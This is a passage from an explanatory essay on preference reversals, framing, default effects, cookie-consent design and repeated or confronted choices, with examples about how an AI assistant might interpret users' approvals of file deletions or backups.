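Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting from the prize, since both are in dollars, and lowering the figure to allow for the risk. Probabilities are hard to convert into dollars, and people don't lower the figure enough. This hardly matters for the likely win, where a seller who starts at $4 needs to take off only five cents, but a seller who starts at $16 needs to take off about $12. Some students multiplied the prize by the chance of winning and ignored the possible loss, which gives $3.96 for the likely win and $5.28 for the large prize. A person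 choosing between the bets doesn't have to produce a dollar figure, so the prize doesn't get extra weight from being in dollars.

A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this account. When the big prize was larger relative to the small one, more people priced the bet with the big prize higher, but the relative size of the prizes did not affect which bet they chose. The amounts they could lose influenced their choices but not their prices.

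The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear if people had a reason to take the bets seriously. Their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), describes experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid some participants a flat fee and let others play for real money. Choices of the likely win led to a reversal 56% of the time among people on the flat fee and 70% of the time among those playing for real money.

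Careful thought didn't remove the effect either. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, 14 students played for money and went through every choice and every price three times. Before the final round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider, but 11 of them still made reversals.

The experimenter then told these students that their answers were inconsistent and, if they resisted, explained how this could cost them money. Suppose someone prefers to play the likely win but values it at $4 and the large prize at $7. An opponent could sell them the large prize for $7, swap it for the likely win, which they prefer, and buy that back for $4. They would end up with no bet and $3 less, and the opponent could start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this trick, and two refused to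 change anything.

These students had weighed the bets about as carefully as anyone could ask, so a reversal is good evidence of a constructed preference but poor evidence of a reflexive answer. Similarly, someone might choose to keep a folder of holiday photographs over a folder of invoices, yet offer more money to recover the invoices, because invoices make them think in terms of money.

### When the wording carries information

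A listener can learn different things from two descriptions of the same facts, because speakers don't pick their words at random. In one experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, people had a full cup of water and an empty one, and had to pour from one into the other and then hand over "a half-empty cup". They tended to hand over the cup that had started full. In another, people describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to mention its successes rather than its failures if the team was strong. A manager who hears that 30 of 50 projects succeeded can reasonably infer that the speaker thinks well of the team.

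Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two logically equivalent wordings must also be information equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them gives the listener no information relevant to the decision. Otherwise, a person with a settled preference may answer them differently. For example, a patient who wants the best treatment has some reason to feel more hopeful when a doctor says "80% are cured" than "20% remain sick".

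There is good evidence that such inferences cause some framing effects. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss them as an explanation for why people prefer beef described as "75% lean" to beef described as "25% fat". Leong and colleagues found in an experiment that people valued a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" more highly than one who "missed 60% of shots". The difference was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they had a better idea of what a typical player achieves. The wording of a medical question swayed these basketball experts as easily as anyone else.

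The objection is weaker against the disease problem, where one version describes both programmes by lives saved and the other describes both by deaths. A speaker who talks about lives saved may be more optimistic, but it isn't clear why that optimism should favour the sure programme over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues, who developed the information account, accept that nobody has established this.

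The psychologist David Mandel suggested another way the two versions might not match. People might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the sure programme sound better in that version. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap between the versions shrank. But Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, in *Exactly* (2013), repeated the experiment with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong effect.

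### When a person has no ranking to report

McKenzie and colleagues also question the assumption that a rational person must rank every pair of options. Economists call preferences complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone who is exactly indifferent between a hat and $15 must prefer the hat to $14.99, but most people don't value a hat that precisely. They may know that it is worth more than $10 and less than $20 to them, and have no view about the amounts in between.

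In larger decisions, a person may have no ranking of the options because their values conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. If his values don't settle the matter, one description of the choice could lead him to go and another to stay, and neither decision would be a mistake.

Incomplete preferences can explain why a rational person's answer changes with the wording, but they also imply that the person had no settled preference. If a user would let an assistant archive a folder under one description but not under another, the user may have incomplete preferences and may have done nothing wrong. The assistant still can't infer from the yes that the user favours archiving the folder over leaving it alone.

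Someone with an incomplete ranking still has many firm preferences. The hat's owner would refuse $5 and accept $50 however the offer was worded. So a changed answer about one pair of options shows only that the person has no firm ranking of that pair, not that they have no preferences about hats or about their files.

### Which wordings make a fair test?

A fair test needs two wordings that give the same facts and the same hints. "May I delete 40 of your 200 photos?" and "May I keep only 160 of your 200 photos?" meet the first condition, because the listener can work out either number from the other. "May I delete 40 photos?" and "May I free up some space?" don't, because someone who hears the second doesn't know what they will lose. "May I delete 40 unwanted photos?" fails the second condition, because "unwanted" conveys the assistant's opinion that nobody will miss them.

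The basketball result suggests limiting the remaining hints by stating in both versions the background facts that people would otherwise guess from the wording, such as how many photos the folder holds and when the user last opened them. The layout and the default should also stay the same, because they can change answers on their own.

Researchers can also show the people being tested both versions and ask them whether the differences justify different answers, an approach Kahneman and Tversky eventually favoured. They reported that people who had been inconsistent usually wished they hadn't been, but gave no figures. When Deborah Frisch asked people who had changed their answers between versions of the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the two versions deserved the same answer.

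McKenzie and colleagues found even less regret when they described ground beef to the same people as "85% lean" and as "15% fat". The ratings differed between the two descriptions for 45% of participants. When everyone then saw both descriptions together and could revise their ratings, only 15% did.

If a person sees both wordings of the question and wants to give the same answer to both, their earlier switch was a mistake by their own standards. If they stand by both answers, they may have seen a relevant difference that the tester missed, or they may just be defending what they said.

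### The yes that survives rewording

Someone who clicks yes on every prompt will pass any rewording test that leaves yes as the easy answer. If an assistant asks "May I remove the old copies?" one week and "Is it OK if I clear out the old copies?" the next, this user will look more consistent than someone who reads both requests and refuses one.

The remedy is to reverse the question so that a consistent person has to change their answer. The assistant could ask "Shall I delete the old copies?" on one occasion and "Shall I keep the old copies?" on another, doing nothing until it has both answers:

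| "Shall I delete the old copies?" | "Shall I keep the old copies?" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Wants them gone |
| No | Yes | Wants to keep them |
| Yes | Yes | Agreed without reading at least one question |
| No | No | Refused without reading, or distrusts the assistant |

One contradictory pair of answers isn't proof, since people sometimes misread a question or change their minds. Several pairs from the same person would be much harder to explain that way.

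If asking everyone twice is impractical, a company could ask each user only one of the two questions, chosen at random. Suppose that a share *r* of users say yes to anything, and that a share *d* of the others want the copies deleted. Then:

Yes to "delete" = *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*

Yes to "keep" = *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)

The two add up to 1 + *r*, so the excess over 100% is *r*, the share who agree with anything. If 80% say yes to deleting and 50% say yes to keeping, *r* is 30%. Of the remaining 70%, about 71% want the copies deleted. This gives an estimate for the group but doesn't identify which users weren't reading. If some users say no to everything, the excess equals the share of automatic yeses minus the share of automatic noes, so it understates how many users answer automatically.

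### How often people agree with both sides

Survey researchers have used reversed questions for decades to measure acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree whatever the question asks. In an American experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. About 57% of another group agreed with the reverse, that social conditions were more to blame. The two figures total roughly 117%, so at least one person in six would apparently have agreed with both statements.

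Jon Krosnick and Presser reviewed many such studies in *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2010). On average, 52% of people agreed with a statement, but 42% disagreed with its opposite. When studies gave the same people both statements, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick and Presser put the average effect at about ten percentage points. It tends to be larger when questions are difficult or when people are tired from answering earlier ones.

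Ten points may be too low an estimate for permission prompts. Someone answering a survey usually hasn't seen the question before and gains nothing by saying yes, whereas a user who approves a request gets back to work. In Anthropic's test with planted requests, most testers approved a command that was clearly dangerous.

Reversed questions can also mislead when the two versions aren't true opposites. In a 1941 experiment, 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. At most 38% can have said yes to allowing the speeches, so the two yes figures add up to no more than 84%. The formula would then give a negative share of people who agree with anything, which is impossible. More likely, "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so some people would say no to both questions. When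 Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found an even larger gap between the two versions. A tester could avoid the problem by adding "not" to the original question, but a careful user could easily overlook the "not" and appear careless.

A person may read two truly opposite questions and still say yes to both because they don't mind either way. Someone who is happy with any seat on a plane can accept whichever one a travel assistant suggests, aisle or window. Reversed questions are therefore most informative about things the person is sure to care about, such as the only copy of their thesis. A user who agrees both to keep it and to delete it almost certainly hasn't read one of the requests.

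## How much of a yes comes from the default and the layout?

A default is the option that takes effect when a person doesn't act, so if the default is yes, they can agree without doing anything. For example, an AI assistant might write, "I'll delete these files tonight unless you object", and treat silence as permission. A researcher can find out how much of such a yes comes from the default by keeping the options the same and changing only what happens to people who do nothing.

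### Pensions

A large American health care and insurance company made this change in 1998. Until then, employees had to sign up to join its pension savings plan. From 1 April, the company enrolled new employees unless they opted out, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a cautious choice with low returns. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the years before and after the change, once each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Only 37% of the earlier group were in the plan, compared with 86% of the later one.

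The later group also mostly kept the company's settings, with 61% saving exactly 3% of their pay, all of it in the money market fund. Only about 1% of earlier employees had picked that combination. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees kept these settings but would probably have joined anyway and saved at a different rate. So the default brought many people into the plan, but it also changed what some willing savers did.

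Madrian and Shea think most of those who hadn't signed up were putting off a complicated decision, so the gap between the 37% and the 86% may include many people who wanted a pension, not only people who were too passive to refuse. Among employees who had to sign up, participation rose with years of service, as it would if people were slowly getting round to it. Among those enrolled automatically, nearly everyone who opted out did so in the first month, and participation then stayed at around 85%. If many had stayed in only because they hadn't got round to leaving, more should have left later.

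Delay can't explain everything, though. Participation was higher among the automatically enrolled newcomers than among employees who had had many years to sign up.

### Organ donation

In the best-known default experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state, where they could confirm or change their organ donor status with a click. White (2021) reports in *The Limits of Defaults* that 82% agreed to be donors when donation was the default and 42% when the default was not to donate. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. This suggests that most participants were willing to donate, and that the opt-in default hid their willingness.

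Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent to organ donation across European countries. In Germany, where people had to opt in, 12% counted as having consented. In neighbouring Austria, where they had to opt out, 99.98% did. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely described the now-famous chart of these figures as showing how many people were willing to donate. Healy (2008), in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, calls that presentation misleading. The Austrian figure counts everyone who had not opted out, including people who had never heard of the rule.

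The difference in actual donations is much smaller. After allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of about 16%. In most countries, relatives have the final say whatever the register records, and doctors may hesitate to rely on a dead person's silence. Hospitals also need the staff and equipment to recover organs in time. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the evidence, concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors and recommends investing in hospital infrastructure.

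The families' veto reflects doubt about whether everyone counted as a donor chose to be one. If everyone believed that 99.98% of Austrians had decided to donate, there would be little reason to ask their relatives.

### How large is the effect in general?

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. When people had a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points on average. Famous examples tend to be more extreme. Across all the results, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine percentages with measures such as the amount of money given.

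The results varied widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were clearly positive, ten were too small or uncertain to tell from zero, and in the other two, fewer people took the option when it was the default. Defaults had larger effects on purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices.

A sceptic could object that researchers publish striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. This objection was central to a 2022 dispute about nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. Defaults, reminders and simpler information are all nudges. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that estimates how many weak results are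 missing, and the average fell to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Daniel Goldstein, who had helped to make organ-donation defaults famous, reported a corrected average of −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

Those averages say little about defaults in particular, because they mix them with quite different nudges. Maier and colleagues also analysed three types of nudge separately:

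| Type of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Helping people follow through | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Changing how the options are arranged, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |

For the first two types, the corrected analysis favours no average effect. For the third, the evidence is inconclusive, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.43. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for this type rose to 0.23. They also note that some nudges may work even if the average is zero. Data Colada objects to averaging such different studies at all.

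Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for missing results among default studies and concluded that, if anything, large effects were underreported. But one of their checks works poorly when results vary as much as these do, so their conclusion is not very reassuring.

Replications help more, because whoever repeats a study usually publishes the result either way. *Defaults versus framing*, by Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, reports a successful replication of the organ-donation experiment. It also reports a replication of an earlier experiment about agreeing to receive health information, in which the wording made a detectable difference but the default did not. The pension result comes from a company's own records. Selective publication could not have created its 49-point gap, though it may be why people have heard of this company and not of others. Defaults can therefore have very large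 effects, but we can't assume that a particular default does without testing it.

### Why people keep the default

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people stick with a default. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it. People may also take the default as advice from whoever set it, or come to regard it as already theirs, so that giving it up feels like a loss.

Each would make a yes mean something different. If a user leaves a setting alone because changing it would take twenty minutes, we learn from the yes mainly that they didn't think the change was worth twenty minutes. If they take the setting as advice from a company they trust, they may have considered the question and decided to defer to someone better informed. A user who feels they already own something may really value it more, but only because of the default, which makes this a constructed preference.

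The pension data contain some good evidence of implied advice. Employees hired before the company began enrolling newcomers automatically had to choose their own investments. Those of them who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to choose the money market fund than those who had joined before it. They had no default to keep out of laziness, so they had probably heard what the company did for new employees and copied it.

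Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how strongly each study's design suggested advice, ownership or saved effort. Defaults had larger effects when the design suggested advice or ownership, while effort made no difference. But the ratings were rough guesses about what participants might have thought, and few of the studies varied the effort of opting out by much. Governments sometimes vary it a lot. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, then began to require a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* covers many kinds of nudge and found the largest effects among those that changed how much effort a choice took, so effort probably does matter when a choice takes enough of it.

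Defaults may also matter more when people have little time. In the four experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had more influence on people who had to decide quickly, and little or none on people who had longer. This fits the idea that people fall back on the default when they can't weigh the options. But *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, reports that nudges work about equally well on people deciding automatically and on people deliberating, and better when the person already wanted the option. So keeping the default isn't a reliable sign of a reflexive answer. Someone can think carefully about a pension contribution, find no strong reason to prefer 5% to 3%, and keep the default.

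### Cookie banners

Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's device, often to track them for advertising. European law requires websites to get consent for most of this tracking, so Europeans now answer more requests for consent on cookie banners than in any other setting.

The leading court case began with an online lottery run by a German company, Planet49. As Norton Rose Fulbright (2019) explains, the login page had two checkboxes. The first was empty, and people had to tick it to play, which meant agreeing to marketing from other companies. The second, which allowed cookies, was already ticked. A federation of German consumer organisations sued, and the EU's Court of Justice held that users do not give valid consent through a pre-ticked box that they must untick to refuse (*Planet49*, 2019). According to *Users must actively consent to cookies* (Etteldorf, 2019), consent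 must be clear, unambiguous and informed.

A pre-ticked box left unchanged, like a logged "accept", doesn't show whether the person read the text, and they may not even have noticed the box. The court therefore required an action. This rules out consent from someone who simply missed the box, but people can also click without paying attention.

A designer who leaves the box empty still chooses the layout. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues varied the cookie notices shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors responded more often to notices in the lower left of the screen than elsewhere. More of them accepted tracking when asked for a single yes or no than when they had to allow each purpose or company separately. Highlighting a button or ticking boxes in advance also had a large effect. Utz and colleagues estimated that if notices left every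 box empty and asked about each purpose separately, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to cookies from other companies.

Most people who leave the boxes empty are ignoring the notice, so we can't conclude that 99.9% of visitors considered tracking and rejected it. Leaving a box as it was, whether empty or pre-ticked, is weak evidence of a considered choice.

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues collected the consent pop-ups of 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal conditions they had drawn from European law. They then tested common designs on 40 people. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Using a banner instead of a pop-up that blocked the whole page made no difference.

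Forty people is a small sample, although each saw many pop-ups. The missing button is still a useful case because the default and the options stay the same. Visitors can still refuse, but it takes more clicks. If a fifth of visitors agree for that reason, their consent shows only that they didn't think refusing was worth the extra clicks. An assistant that offers a large "Allow" button and puts "Don't allow" inside a settings menu will probably get the same kind of yes.

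### What people would choose without the push

If a default changes many people's choices, it isn't obvious what those people want. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018), the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck show how much we can infer about preferences from observing the same choice under two defaults, even if each person chooses only once.

Suppose an assistant can keep a backup of every file it deletes. For a randomly chosen half of users, backups are on unless the user turns them off, and 80% end up with them. For the other half, backups are off unless the user turns them on, and 30% end up with them. Assume for now that nobody would go against both defaults, turning backups off when they are on and on when they are off. The users must then divide like this:

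| Type of user | When backups start on | When backups start off | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always has backups | Keeps them on | Turns them on | 30% |
| Never has backups | Turns them off | Keeps them off | 20% |
| Follows the default | Keeps them on | Keeps them off | 50% |

The 30% of users who turned backups on and the 20% who turned them off would make the same choice under either default. Of these consistent users, 30 out of 50, or 60%, prefer backups. The choice of the remaining 50% would depend on the default.

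We can't tell from these choices whether the half who follow the default want backups. The share of all users who want them could be anywhere from 30%, if none of that half do, to 80%, if all of them do. A company that reported either "80% of our users choose backups" or "only 30% want them" would be presenting one end of that range as the answer.

Even this range depends on four assumptions. The two groups of users must be alike, which random assignment takes care of. The default must not change what people want. Those who would choose the same thing under both defaults must really want it. And there must be nobody who would reject the default whichever way it was set.

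The last assumption can fail if some users distrust the company. They might turn off whatever it turns on, and turn on whatever it leaves off because they suspect it would be good for them. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. Suppose 20% of users are contrary in this way. They would account for everyone who turned backups off, and for two-thirds of the 30% who turned them on. Only 10% of users would then be consistent, all in favour of backups, and the other 90% could want anything. If we can't rule out contrary users, the share of users who want backups could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

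### Narrowing the range

An analyst who wants a single figure instead of a range must assume something about how people who follow the default differ from those who don't. The strongest assumption is that the two groups don't differ in what they want, in which case the 60% found among consistent users would hold for everyone.

A weaker assumption specifies only whether people who want backups are more or less likely than others to act on their preference. If they are more likely, the consistent group contains too many of them, and the share of the whole population that wants backups lies between 30% and 60%. If they are less likely, the share lies between 60% and 80%.

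Another approach is to compare similar people. Imagine that half the users are experienced and half are new:

| Users | Have backups when on by default | Have backups when off by default | Consistent users | Share of consistent users who want backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 70% | 50% | 80% | 62.5% |
| New | 90% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone | 80% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

Experienced users make up half of all users but four fifths of the consistent ones, so the overall figure of 60% mostly describes them. If consistent and inconsistent users with the same level of experience want the same things, the share for everyone is the average of 62.5% for experienced users and 50% for the rest, or about 56%. This adjustment works only if experience accounts for the relevant differences between consistent and inconsistent users.

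A company could also run an experiment that makes people less dependent on the default without changing what they want, for example by giving them more time or making the setting easier to change. Suppose that with more time, 75% have backups when the setting starts on and 40% when it starts off. The share who follow the default has fallen from 50% to 35%. Of the 15 points who now choose for themselves, 10 want backups and 5 don't. The company learns what these people prefer, which it couldn't see before, and can narrow the share of all people who want backups to between 40% and 75%. If the extra time changed what people wanted, the comparison would no longer work.

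Goldin and Reck applied their method to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied, using a somewhat different sample in which 49.1% joined when they had to sign up and 85.9% when they had to opt out. Under the basic assumptions, 63% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan. Among all employees, the share who preferred to be in the plan could be anywhere from 49% to 86%. Groups with more consistent employees also tended to prefer the plan more, which suggested an upper limit of about 78%. Comparing employees of similar age, pay, sex and race gave an estimate of 75%, and a model in which people ignore the default only when enough is at stake gave 69%.

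These estimates are close enough to suggest that most employees wanted the pension. But among those under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of the consistent ones preferred to stay out. Young, low-paid employees also tended to leave within two years, before they had earned the right to keep the company's contributions, so staying out may have been sensible.

The most doubtful assumption here is that the default doesn't change what people want, because there is evidence that some employees took the company's choices as advice. Goldin and Reck reply that if employees had taken the default savings rate of 3% as advice, those who hadn't been enrolled automatically would have moved their savings towards it, and they did not. But the late joiners who copied the money market fund do seem to have taken the company's choice as advice. Perhaps people took the company's advice on where to invest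 but not on how much to save. Neither observation shows whether they took automatic enrolment as advice to join at all.

For permission requests, the greater danger is that people make the same mistake under both defaults. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method can't detect such mistakes. Suppose the backup question appears in a box with one large green button, "Use backups", and a third of the users who always end up with backups press it without reading. They look consistent, so the method counts them as wanting backups. Excluding them leaves 20% of users who always choose backups on purpose and 20% who always refuse them, so the 60% majority among consistent users becomes an even split. The company would detect this only if it also varied which button was large and green.

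## What does asking again reveal?

A user who always presses the largest button, whatever the default, will look consistent, even when an assistant repeats the question a week later. What a tester learns from a second answer therefore depends on how they ask for it. In a blind repeat, the tester repeats the question without mentioning the earlier answer, and learns how stable the answer is. In a confrontation, the tester shows the person two of their answers that conflict, asks whether they want to change either, and learns which answers the person will stand by.

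### Blind repeats

Suppose someone choosing between A and B picks A 75% of the time, depending on their mood and what comes to mind. If they answer twice, they pick A both times in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of pairs, and B both times in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. They therefore agree with themselves in 62.5% of pairs. For someone who picks A with probability *p*, the rate of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)²:

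| Person | Picks A or says yes | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Leans towards A | 75% | 62.5% |
| Strongly prefers A | 95% | 90.5% |
| Says yes to everything | 100% | 100% |

Someone who has no attitude on a question and guesses between two options will give the same answer twice half the time. Someone with a strong preference, who favours A by three to one, will do so 62.5% of the time, which is not far above chance. A habitual yes-sayer will score higher than both, so a blind repeat can expose guessing but not habit.

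Group averages are harder to interpret. In the surveys that Jenke and King examined, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer to an identical question. That would happen if everyone gave their more usual answer about 87% of the time, or if 54% of people never changed and the other 46% guessed, since half of the guessers would switch. Two answers per person can't separate these cases. A long series could, because in the second case only the guessers would ever switch.

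It also matters how long you wait before asking again, because people may just repeat a remembered answer after a minute and may have changed their minds for good reasons after a year.

### Changing an answer on purpose

People sometimes give different answers even when they know the question is the same. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 people to choose between lotteries, and paid them for one round drawn at random. In one part, each question came up three times with other questions in between, and participants weren't told about the repetition. Ninety percent answered the same question differently at least once. In a later part, the experimenters told participants beforehand that they would see each question three times in a row, and 71% still changed an answer.

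Memory lapses can't explain a change from one screen to the next. General carelessness can't explain most of these changes either, because people switched almost only when neither lottery was clearly better.

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of these people were randomising deliberately. Someone who picks the safe lottery in two rounds and the risky one in the third has given themselves a two-thirds chance of the safe lottery and a one-third chance of the risky one, if the computer draws that question for payment. This could appeal to a person who judges lotteries by several standards and worries about the worst score. The safe lottery may look poor by one standard and the risky lottery by another, while a mixture is tolerable by both.

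Participants' own accounts fit this explanation. In a final questionnaire, 79% of those who had switched between announced repeats said they had done so on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify. For some questions, participants could also pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once, again only when neither lottery was clearly better.

The researchers got similar results outside the main experiment. When they asked one question three times in a row, with ten times as much money at stake, half the participants changed their answer. So did 34% of people choosing between sums of money at different dates, and 42% of people dividing money among participants.

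The main rival explanation is noise. In the drift-diffusion model, a person with a weak preference will sometimes reach the threshold for the option they like less, so their answers vary unintentionally. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that this can't explain why people change their answers when told that a question is being repeated, because someone who knows the question is the same has no reason to weigh it again. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. If people do weigh the question again each time, noise could also explain the changes.

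In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) defend the noise explanation. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that the difference in value between two lotteries did little to predict switching once they had labelled the questions as hard or easy. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that the original questions were all either very close or very lopsided, so the label already captured nearly all the information about the difference in value. When they reanalysed the unannounced repeats, they found that people switched more when the two lotteries were closer in value.

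They then ran three experiments of their own. In one, they used 20 pairs of lotteries to estimate how much each participant valued different gambles. They used another 37 pairs, most of them neither very close in value nor very lopsided, to look for inconsistency. Participants again switched more often as the options approached equal value. They could also openly choose to randomise between two lotteries at no cost. If they had been switching in order to randomise, the mixture they chose openly should have matched the proportions in their repeated answers, but it did not.

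In a second experiment, when the researchers halved all the prizes in some pairs, bringing the two lotteries closer in value, people let a coin decide more often. Being nearly indifferent therefore seems to make people both more inconsistent and more willing to randomise. That could explain why the same people tend to do both, even if neither causes the other.

When tossing the coin cost money, 56 of the 221 participants, or 25%, paid for it at least once, close to the 29% in the original experiment. So although people used the coin in only 4.5% of the cases where they could, this does not seem to be strong evidence against a taste for randomising.

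The noise explanation now looks more plausible for unannounced repeats, the kind an assistant would normally use to check an answer. It is less convincing for announced repeats, where most people switched and then said they had meant to. They may have made up a reason afterwards, or may have thought that an experimenter who asks the same thing three times wants varied answers.

Both sides agree that people mostly change their answers when they have little reason to favour either option. If a user approves deleting some old screenshots on Monday and refuses on Thursday, they probably don't care much either way, though they may have thought about it both times.

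### Showing people their own contradictions

In a confrontation, the tester asks the person why their answer changed, rather than having to guess as in a blind repeat. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had 596 Cornell students make imaginary retirement investments, with the same investment shown in several forms. For example, one screen showed a gamble in two stages, with a 50% chance at each, and another showed it as a single draw with the chances already multiplied. Among the 237 students who came back for another session two to four weeks later, 26.1% initially chose differently in these two forms.

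After the students made all their choices, the researchers showed them pairs of those choices side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both. Students could change one choice, switch both or leave both alone. About half of the pairs were placebos, in which the two choices already agreed. The students who attended both sessions revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9% of the placebos.

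Over the two sessions, these students' inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible cases. Circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of the possible cases. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that students became more or less cautious about risk on average, so reconsidering seems to have removed errors without shifting choices in one direction overall.

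One inconsistency did not become less common. Students sometimes chose differently at a given point when the screen also showed, in grey, what could have happened earlier but hadn't. Under standard theory, those lost possibilities are irrelevant. When students saw their two choices together, they mostly left them different, perhaps because an outcome feels worse when they know they narrowly missed a better one.

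In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about rules of rational choice before confronting them with their choices. They described six rules using coloured circles and asked participants whether they wanted each rule to choose for them. One rule, transitivity, requires anyone who picks A over B and B over C to also pick A over C. Participants wanted the rules about 85% of the time. They then chose between lotteries for real money, and those who had wanted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

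When a participant's choice broke a rule they had asked for, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict and let them change the choice, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. Participants changed the choice to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third, they kept both the choice and the rule. The researchers interpret the original choices in the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards.

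That conclusion depends heavily on the rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, obtained the same overall results from the original data, then looked at each rule separately. They found clear evidence that people regarded their violations as mistakes for only two rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter says that someone who picks the apple from an apple, a pear and a plum should still pick the apple when there is no plum. Bayle and colleagues tested this rule online with 451 new participants and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller.

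They found no such evidence for the other four rules. One is that a person should prefer a lottery with better chances of winning, which hardly anyone would dispute in the abstract. Bayle and colleagues suggest that when a rule involves complicated lotteries, people may not recognise a violation even when shown the conflict. If so, a person who leaves a contradiction unchanged hasn't necessarily endorsed it.

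People may also have reasons for breaking a rule. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used lotteries such as these, where a random number decides which column applies:

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each lottery has a 20% chance of paying €30. The first also has a 42% chance of paying €9, compared with 38% for the second, so the first is slightly better overall. But if the last column comes up, a person who took the first lottery gets nothing and knows that the other would have paid €30. Someone who hates that kind of regret might knowingly take the second.

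When Herweg and colleagues let people revise their choices and their opinion of the rules, about 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Intentional violations were the majority for three of the four rules tested, but not for the rule about better chances. The researchers could classify only about half of the participants overall, so the 70% does not describe everyone who broke a rule.

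### Correcting a mistake or pleasing the experimenter

Someone who sees two of their answers side by side can easily guess that the experimenter has found a fault, and may change one to look sensible. The same could happen if an assistant told a user, "Last week you asked me to keep these files, but today you approved deleting them."

The placebos in the retirement experiment show that students didn't change answers merely because someone asked about them. But students whose two answers already matched had nothing to fix, so the placebos can't show how many of the other revisions came from embarrassment at being inconsistent. Letting students switch both answers or leave both alone reduces that pressure without removing it. Students kept one inconsistency, which is better evidence that they weren't just trying to please, because then they would presumably have fixed it too.

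As a different safeguard, Nielsen and Rehbeck included absurd rules, such as one that picks C over A for anyone who prefers A to B and B to C. Participants wanted these only about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing with whatever the experimenters offered. Herweg and colleagues object that the absurd rules may have made the sensible ones look better by comparison. When they left the absurd rules out, described the remaining ones as "choice assistants" and let everyone revise everything, the share of people who wanted a rule ranged from about 40% to over 80%. They also changed the lotteries and how they displayed them, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from removing the absurd rules.

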